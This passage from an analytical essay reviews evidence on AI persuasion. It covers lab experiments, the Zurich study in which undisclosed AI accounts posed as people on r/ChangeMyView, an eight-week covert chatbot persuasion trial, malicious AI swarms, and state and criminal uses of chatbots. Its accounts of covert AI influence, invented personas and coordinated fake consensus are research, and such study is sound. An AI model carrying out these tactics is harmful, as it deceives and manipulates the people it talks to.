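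The study also found that accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims accurate. But when the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

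The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a great many claims may run out of true ones. However, listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A manipulator who wants to change political opinions could therefore do well by sending everyone a stream of plausible claims, without using profiles.

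### Single messages and longer relationships

A profile of the recipient should be more useful for a single message than for a conversation, because the sender of a single message cannot learn from replies. Campaigners use the term "microtargeting" for fitting messages to individuals or small groups. Experiments on microtargeting have produced conflicting results.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* gives the most favourable results for personalised messages. Its researchers had ChatGPT write consumer and political messages to match people's psychological profiles. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues describe another early experiment, in which Simchon and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword political advertisements for different personality types. The tailored versions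 were slightly more persuasive. But when Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details, its targeted messages were not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested customised messages and interactive ones on controversial American issues. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger 19-model study, however, found that interaction was more persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%.

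The way researchers measure success may explain some of the disagreement. People may like a message that suits them without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive a message feels from how far it changes someone's attitude. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity.

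*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations and, unlike most of these experiments, included messages tailored to the wrong kind of person as a control. These mismatched messages did worse than generic ones in both studies. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones only in the second study. The paper suggests that readers may find a message that seems meant for someone else less relevant than one meant for nobody in particular. This supports the earlier point that unreliable profiles can be worse than none.

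None of these experiments gave the persuader a long history with the target. Over months, personalisation might work mainly by building a relationship rather than by choosing better arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026), which follows users of personalised models over time, describes an experiment in which personalisation made people more inclined to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. That does not establish that such friendships make people easier to persuade. The title of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment covered in the next section, suggests that repeated contact alone has little effect.

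### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

All of these experiments test whether adding information about a person improves persuasion. For *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed a game that a persuader can win reliably only by knowing what the target believes and wants.

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things. In the game about AI policy, for instance, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. That makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The target likes some of the effects, dislikes others or is indifferent to them. In every game, the researchers arranged the facts like this:

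- The persuader wants the target to choose A.
- With the five facts it starts with, the target prefers C.
- If it also learns two particular facts, it prefers A.
- If it learns all nine, it prefers B.

The persuader must therefore reveal two facts and withhold two others. In one example, it wins by mentioning that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety. If it also mentions that B would increase both speed and trust, the target chooses B.

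In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or work this out from the conversation. Guessing rarely succeeds. If a persuader mentions n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither of the two harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that no harmful one has come up. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

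Moore and colleagues ran this game in three experiments, each with a different kind of target. In the first, the target was a program with fixed values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the second, the targets were people. The researchers assigned them values and gave them a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, people used their own values, which they had described in a survey. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

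| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's state. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing that many facts usually includes revealing one of the harmful ones. When o3 could see the target's state, it won about three times as often as people did. It could work out which facts to mention if it knew the target's state, but it was bad at discovering that state. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4.

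In the second experiment, where the targets were people, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game when the target's state was hidden and still succeeded about half the time. It was also more persuasive than the human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the two where it could see the target's state.

People made persuasion easier by volunteering what they wanted, but that is only part of the explanation. The researchers calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment. In o3's hidden games, it would have picked o3's proposal only 2% of the time. Some of the difference between people's choices and the program's looks harmless. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People's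 choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the program's would have, and in 19% of games they served them better. In the third experiment, o3 could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation, for example, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

Persuaders can thus succeed without discovering what is in the target's mind, so a program's success at persuasion does not prove that it has a good model of the target. Such a model can still help. When people used their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% once it could see the target's survey answers, by far the largest benefit of personal knowledge in any of these experiments with human targets.

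The result is also fragile, because the two percentages come from 23 and 18 games. The researchers discarded 224 of the 422 games in that experiment because the target's first choice did not fit the values in their survey answers. Under a looser rule for discarding games, the difference is no longer significant. With assigned values, the rise from 51% to 66% could easily be due to chance.

The failure against the program may also be out of date. The experiments used the April 2025 version of o3, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. However, OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had failed in the same way, so the weakness persisted through one upgrade. Moore and colleagues interpret it as a lack of causal understanding of other minds, but they accept that poor planning, limited memory or an unusually uncommunicative partner could also explain it. A newer model that asked better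 questions might do much better in the hidden condition. The gain would probably be smaller against people, because they already reveal so much.

### Why the results differ

Poor profiles do not fully explain why personalisation adds so little. Weak results from demographic targeting are unsurprising, because six demographic facts are a poor guide to which argument will move someone. But the 19-model study used people's actual opinions and reasons, and personalisation still added only 0.43 points.

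How much harm a wrong remark does to the persuader's case seems to matter more. In an ordinary political discussion, a persuader can keep adding claims for its own side, and the unpersuasive ones do little harm. In the game with three proposals, the persuader loses by giving one fact too many, and o3's success against the program depended almost entirely on knowing the target. Most conversations between these extremes have not been tested. The target of an unsolicited message from a stranger may stop reading after a sentence or two, so choosing the right opening could matter a good deal.

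Listeners may also differ less than the case for tailoring assumes. The earlier calculation with safety-minded and cost-minded listeners showed that a profile helps only if it changes which message is best. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems used the same fact-heavy approach with everyone, and their lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. This suggests that one general approach works on most kinds of people, though it does not prove that the same arguments suited everybody.

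For political opinions, then, premise 2 is only weakly true. A profile probably helps a little, and a manipulator who already has one might as well use it, but most of the persuasive effect is available without it. The premise could be much stronger for fraud, which none of these experiments tested. If a caller knows the name of someone's bank and that their son is travelling abroad, those details make the lie believable without a better argument.

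### What a decisive experiment would vary

A better test would randomly assign each participant to a persuader given one of the following: no information about the participant, demographic facts, the participant's real beliefs and reasons, a long history of the participant's conversations, or another person's profile. The last group is essential because a profile may help partly by giving the model something to talk about, as it did in Li and colleagues' burglar game. The baseline should be the best generic persuader available.

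The experimenters would also need to vary the length of the exchange, from a single message to a long conversation. They would need to hold the number of factual claims constant, since otherwise a profile might appear to work only because it leads the model to include more of them. The experiment should cover both topics on which people are known to respond to different arguments and topics on which the same argument works for nearly everyone. If tailoring helps only on the first kind, the reasoning behind it is right but applies to a narrow range of topics.

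Researchers could test whether better models of the target lead to more persuasion by recording what the persuader believes about the target after each turn and checking it against the target's own answers. Success rates alone cannot show this. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated target that breaks each message into separate claims, updates a network of linked beliefs and then writes a reply. Researchers could use this simulation to find the most informative conditions before they recruit anyone.

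Sample size is the main practical obstacle to detecting a benefit from personalisation. Suppose people's final ratings typically vary by 20 points around what their first ratings would predict. An experiment would then need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point benefit, and about 34,000 in each group for a benefit of 0.43 points.

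## Covert AI influence in everyday online conversation

Almost everyone in the persuasion experiments described so far had agreed to talk to a stranger and knew that researchers were watching. Premise 4 is that an operator can also influence people who haven't agreed to this. Two field experiments bear on it. In one, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that posed as people on a debating forum, and the accounts did far better than human commenters usually do there. In the other, a chatbot worked arguments about economic policy into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks and barely changed their views. These people knew they were talking to a chatbot, but not that it was trying to persuade them. Hiding that aim probably handicapped the chatbot much more than hiding that they were AI handicapped the Zurich accounts, which could argue openly.

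### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers, who have remained anonymous, used undisclosed accounts to post AI-written replies there. An archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers' withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

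1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the program saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
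3. The program wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account then posted it after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to the profiling model, which were to look for clues such as regional slang and mentions of retirement. The instructions also included the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

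The table shows how often each type of comment earned a delta.

| Type of comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The experiment gave no good evidence that personalisation helped. The personalised replies did better than the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8 points in either direction. For the same reason, the experiment could not rule out a useful benefit. The demographic guesses may have added little because the generic program already had the poster's own account of what they believed and why. The 19-model study found a similarly small benefit from adding a profile to a conversation.

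Training on successful comments seems to have made the replies worse, but the difference may also be due to the models used. The community-aligned condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two conditions drew on three different models.

### Why deltas are a weak measure

The draft ranks the personalised replies above 99% of the forum's regular users and 98% of its most successful ones. These figures may not show superhuman persuasion, because a delta is a much looser measure than a rating of someone's opinion before and after a conversation. In the draft's example, which the researchers lightly edited, the poster gives a delta as thanks for raising factors they had ignored, which someone can do without changing their opinion. The researchers did not ask anyone later what they believed, and the people awarding deltas had come to the forum to have their views challenged.

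The study also had no control group of posts without an AI comment. Some posters who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a human commenter who made the same point later, so the delta rate overstates how many people the AI caused to reconsider.

The comparison with human comments has a different problem. A popular post attracts many replies, some of them hasty, while the AI accounts always posted the best of 16 attempts and usually replied early. According to the draft, its results held up after adjusting for reply speed. Ranking the accounts against individual regulars partly corrects for the hasty comments, but not for people choosing which posts to answer.

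Finally, more than half of the data is missing. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared, which left 478. Posters may be more likely to delete a discussion that went badly for them, or one that changed their mind. At worst, if none of the missing posts produced a delta, the overall rate for the AI accounts would fall from about 15% to about 7%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The missing posts therefore probably do not explain the whole difference.

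The experiment is better evidence of AI's ability to join online conversations than of its power to persuade. According to the draft, no user of the forum ever suggested that AI had written the comments, and the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. Some readers may have had suspicions and said nothing, but the accounts still operated for four months in a community that forbids AI-generated comments.

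### False identities

The accounts concealed that they were programs and also claimed false identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators found that they had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label every comment in the archive. The account claimed an identity for itself in 42.9% of the comments and referred to an identity that might apply to the reader in 46.1%. It did at least one of the two in 67.2%. Many of the false claims were mundane. One account said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

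The 67.2% figure needs to be interpreted with care because the label for targeting a reader's identity was broad enough to include a comment about why teenagers seek mental health diagnoses, whether or not the poster was a teenager. The share of comments with a false identity is more informative because any job, sex or personal history that a program claims is false.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 93.3% of the comments contained disagreement and 74.8% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws. They describe both figures as far above human norms, but the human figures come from other research, not from the same threads. The disagreement is unsurprising because the forum's rules require it. The heavy use of sources is more interesting because it resembles the fact-heavy style that worked best in the laboratory.

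The archive does not record which condition each comment came from, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. The lies may therefore have contributed nothing to the accounts' success. If they did help, a manipulator could use a profile to choose a persona that the target will trust, but a claim such as "I'm a nurse" may work on most readers without any profile.

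### The response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

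The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university soon told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process.

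The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. That method can show how people rate an argument, but not how they respond to a stranger who lies to them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the Zurich experiment is more realistic because it was unethical, since real manipulators will also lie. This is a fair point about the experiment's relevance, but it doesn't make deltas a better measure.

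### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People who use an AI company's chatbot already know they are talking to an AI, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to conceal the attempt to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, tested how well this works.

They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

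- **Hidden argument:** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Open argument:** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a bot that openly challenged their view.
- **No argument:** people used the ordinary chatbot and ended with a conversation about something unrelated.

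The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate experiment on basic income, they moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively.

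### Why hiding the purpose weakens the argument

This is partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered the subject.

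Scarcity explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the chance of seeing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations for each person the argument reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the average effect, but only to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

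The arguments were also weak. The chatbot could raise basic income at most once in a session, and a filter removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the topic saw the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but their opinions did not shift any more.

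Timing favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the hidden argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the argument's estimated effect on those it reached rose to 0.14 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was included, but it suggests that some of the tenfold gap arose because the hidden argument's effect faded before the survey.

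Arguing harder would have made the chatbot easier to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as before. The open conversation was about 11 times as persuasive as the hidden arguments, and it raised people's ratings of whether the bot was trying to persuade them by about 12 times as much. The two comparisons used different baselines, so the similar ratios may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that hiding the arguments let the chatbot persuade people without making them more likely to notice.

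This limit does not apply to an account that poses as a person in a debate. Arguing is normal there, so the Zurich accounts only had to hide that they were AI. They could disagree openly and at length, with a median of 226 words per comment.

Passing as human may not make an AI's arguments more convincing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were more persuaded as a result. If this holds for subjects people care about, the main benefits of posing as human are access to places that ban AI and the ability to claim personal experience.

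### What the chatbot experiment leaves untested

The eight-week experiment is good evidence that a company would gain little by adding a discreet political instruction to its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about a manipulator who models individuals, because the chatbot looked for openings in the conversation but was not told to work out which argument would suit each person. The experiment also did not test several things such a manipulator could do.

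One way a persona might gain more influence is to build a relationship first, for example by being someone's confidant for a year. Participants in the study had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the arguments began, and mostly for practical tasks. The effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference was not statistically significant.

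A manipulator could also pick people who are wavering. In the experiment, people near the middle of the opinion scale moved no further than those at the ends, which is some evidence that this would not help much. However, a middling score can mean that someone has never thought about basic income, not that they are torn. A fraudster or recruiter would also choose the moment, for example just after the target had lost a job.

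The topic also made the chatbot's task easier than usual, because few people have strong views on basic income. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. On the other hand, participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them more wary. The chatbot worked alone, so the experiment did not test what several apparently unconnected speakers could do together.

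### Coordinated groups of AI personas

A coordinated group of AI agents is often called a swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easy to recognise.

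The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People treat agreement among others as evidence, which is reasonable if the others reached their views independently. Suppose someone in a local forum starts at even odds on whether the water company is hiding a leak, and each independent complaint from a neighbour multiplies the odds by 1.5. Six complaints bring the odds to about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If one operator wrote all six, together they deserve at most the weight of a single complaint, which would bring the probability to 60%. The operator can mislead readers this way without making any message especially persuasive or tailoring it to anyone.

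A swarm could also get around the limit that the eight-week experiment found. A lone speaker who keeps returning to the same subject attracts suspicion, but six speakers who each mention it once may not. One persona might ask an innocent-sounding question, another might supply local detail, and a third might object weakly and then change its mind, which gives real members an example to follow. Others would only click "like" on the posts.

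Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to benefit from learning from replies. They suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments on wording and spread the winners "at machine speed". This would be one way to build the missing payoff table for conversation, but the main constraint is the number of people an operator can reach. To have an 80% chance of telling a message that 3% of people answer from one that 2% answer, an operator would need to send each message to about 3,800 people. A thousand personas could do this quickly, unlike a single account. The operator would also be learning which messages get replies, and these may be quite different from the messages that change beliefs.

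Much of this remains a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional and say that platform design will affect how serious they become. More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, still presents swarms infiltrating political communities as a "plausible scenario". It suggests that operators could signal membership of a community by combining names, accents, clothing, religious symbols and political memories. The Zurich accounts were not a swarm in this sense, because their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads and the accounts almost never appeared in the same discussion.

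### Keeping a persona consistent

An AI swarm needs personas that stay consistent. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), a study from King's College London, tested whether small models running on a laptop could maintain them. Olejnik wrote eight short personas, such as a sarcastic and aggressive far-right one and an empathetic moderate, and gave them to four models. For each model, each persona replied to 180 posts from r/ChangeMyView and then to the comment on each post that had won a delta for a persuasive argument, producing 11,520 replies in total.

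Persona design affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the personas had to answer a counterargument, they stuck to their ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content. Olejnik concludes that small groups and even individuals can fully automate the production of such material. In a shorter piece, *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025), he stresses that AI companies, which can detect and shut down misuse of the models they host, cannot see how a model is used on the operator's own computer.

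The study involved no human readers. A language model judged how well each reply fitted its persona, and that judge was a version of one of the four models tested. The personas had no long history to remember, so the results show consistency across topics but not over months of acquaintance. A character that becomes more extreme when contradicted may be better at rallying people who already agree than at persuading those who don't.

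### Why laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory and found almost none, even though Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI systems can out-persuade expert humans. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to the poor record of foreign influence operations, and he doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting the chip-maker Nvidia sell to China changed anyone's mind.

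His explanation is that real persuaders have to win people's attention, which is guaranteed in experiments. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, agrees in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting someone's attention and changing a view they already hold.

The figures support them. Tadepalli cites a campaign whose chatbots canvassed voters by text message. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Suppose the campaign contacted a million people, and all 17,000 who replied had a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which had an effect of 21 percentage points. That would change about 3,600 votes, or 0.36% of the people contacted. The true number would be lower, because people care more about candidates than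 about basic income. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. It puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, a useful but not revolutionary saving over the $100 for traditional methods.

Waiting for people to raise politics themselves would not solve the problem, because they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

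Distrust probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Velez and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which language models persuaded people less when they seemed politically biased. But in Tomaino's experiments, people who knew they were talking to a program put up less resistance. These findings are compatible if people dislike programs that seem biased but see no reason to argue with ones that seem neutral. In that case, hiding whom a program serves would help a manipulator more than hiding that it is a program.

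The effect of competing messages is harder to assess. A participant in a laboratory hears one side for a quarter of an hour and then fills in a survey, while a voter goes on to hear from friends, newspapers and the other party. Exposure to competing messages may help explain why the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had mostly disappeared within months. But none of the experiments discussed here varied how much opposition people heard afterwards, so any estimate of its effect is a guess.

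The remaining possibility is that the influence exists and nobody has noticed it. Tadepalli's evidence rules out very large effects better than moderate ones. Most of the AI spending he describes went on advertisements rather than the kind of conversations that did so well in experiments, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have fared without the advertisements. If polls can miss by four points for ordinary reasons, they cannot reveal a one-point shift. Even the eight-week experiment, with 2,566 people in its final comparison, had a margin of error of nearly 3 points on its hypothetical vote. Known operations are also a biased sample, because investigators probably find the clumsier ones. Reddit says it did not know about the Zurich accounts until the experiment was over.

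Linch weighs the same conflict and gives more credence to the apparent lack of real-world impact, placing current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. That seems about right for mass politics. But elections are a poor guide to manipulation aimed at only a few people, because someone who wants one engineer to open an attachment, or a dozen residents to drop a complaint, could succeed without affecting any polls.

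## Intelligence services and state influence operations

Governments want to influence individuals as well as elections. Premise 5 requires that they want models of individuals and prefer these to cruder methods. The documented cases support the premise where a government is interested in particular people, such as a foreign leader, a possible recruit or a dissident. But when governments try to sway the public, they mostly produce content in bulk or play on grievances that whole groups share. The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has caught worked this way, and it used AI mainly for paperwork.

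### Predicting foreign leaders

In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a tool that lets its analysts question chatbots standing in for foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency's analysts have long written profiles of leaders to predict how they will behave. A chatbot can also answer questions that a written profile doesn't cover, such as how the leader would react to a particular sanction or concession.

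Leaders are easy to imitate because they leave behind a huge amount of text, and ChatGPT's personality ratings agreed best with human ones for well-known people. But predicting what leaders will do is hard because their speeches are performances, often drafted by staff and sometimes intended to mislead foreign agencies. A chatbot based on those speeches may reproduce what a leader would say in a crisis without correctly predicting the leader's actions.

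An agency would also struggle to check such a chatbot's accuracy. Suppose it correctly predicts 70% of a leader's yes-or-no decisions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The agency would need nearly 50 decisions to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot does better than chance, and few leaders make that many comparable decisions about war or trade. No public data show whether the CIA's chatbots predict better than its analysts.

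An intelligence agency that models how a leader thinks can help prevent disasters, for example by predicting that the leader would mistake a military exercise for an invasion. Such prediction is not manipulation, but the agency could also use the same model to choose which false report to plant.

### Choosing and approaching individuals

Recruiters have more to lose from a failed approach than propagandists do. If one recipient in ten reports a suspicious email, an operation that emails five officials has a 41% chance of being reported, and one that emails fifty has a more than 99% chance. A model that identifies the five officials most likely to accept, and what to offer them, could therefore be valuable even if it is only roughly accurate.

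OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an apparent recruitment attempt. Users probably in China had ChatGPT draft emails from a supposed Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails offered paid consultancy to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The users told the model to cite each recipient's public-sector career as proof that the recipient was right for the job. The emails promised relaxing, confidential work with bonuses, and the users always tried to move the recipient to a video call. One user also asked how to install live face-swapping software.

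The users uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of one American living in Shanghai and asked for an email based on it. This gave them only a limited model of the person, because LinkedIn shows where someone has worked but not whether they are in debt or resent their employer. Ordinary recruitment agencies personalise their emails just as much. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had replied and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails.

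Governments can build much fuller profiles when they control the data. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises several cases that Anthropic discovered. A consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Iranian actors used Claude to build a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. Governments also used Claude to help select surveillance targets. Dossiers like these can help a government decide whom to watch or detain without having to persuade anyone.

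The operations that Chinese officials call "cyber special operations" are closer to opponent modelling, because some of them depend on how a particular person will react. OpenAI learned of them from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports. The reports refer to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. The operators claimed to have posted abuse under the X posts of Hui Bo, a dissident, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke the platform's rules.

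This plan relied on predicting that Hui would respond angrily and that X's automated moderation would act on the complaints. Using the moderation system this way is an example of what Manheim called adversarial optimisation, because it exploits a blind spot in someone else's software. X did restrict Hui's account, although OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints.

Other tactics needed much less insight into the target. The operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. They also claimed to have posed as American immigration officials to warn a critic apparently living in the United States, and to have put up hostile posters near the homes of another critic's relatives. Such tactics would frighten almost anyone, so an operator needs the target's address and a list of relatives more than a detailed model of how the target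 thinks.

Democracies have used some comparable methods. In 2014, news organisations began publishing documents about the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, that were leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The unit's training slides suggested discrediting people by luring them into a sexual "honey trap", changing the photographs on their social media accounts, or writing to their colleagues, neighbours and friends. In a 2011 paper for JTRIG, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami listed persuasion, conformity, obedience and psychological profiling among the subjects the unit could draw on. GCHQ said that all its work was lawful and subject to strict oversight. The documents are good evidence of what the unit taught its staff, but they reveal little about how well the methods worked, and they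 long predate today's language models.

Some criminals appear to track their targets more closely than most of these state operations do. A network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men and had ChatGPT generate daily reports on its victims. The reports listed a "kill" value for each victim, which was the scammers' estimate of how much to demand in the final stage. Fraudsters can also correct their estimates quickly because they see who pays, while propagandists get no such signal when a reader changes their mind.

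### Shaping public opinion

Personal profiles made messages very little more persuasive in the 19-model study, so a government with a model of each voter may gain little by sending each one a different message.

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made the profiling of voters famous. Its parent company had also worked for Western governments. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had not consented, and said it could fit political messages to people's personalities. It advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. Britain's Information Commissioner finished investigating in 2020 and thought this was probably an exaggeration. She found that the company had mostly used common techniques and that some of its staff doubted the reliability of its work.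 The company did misuse data, but nobody has shown that its personality profiles changed how people voted.

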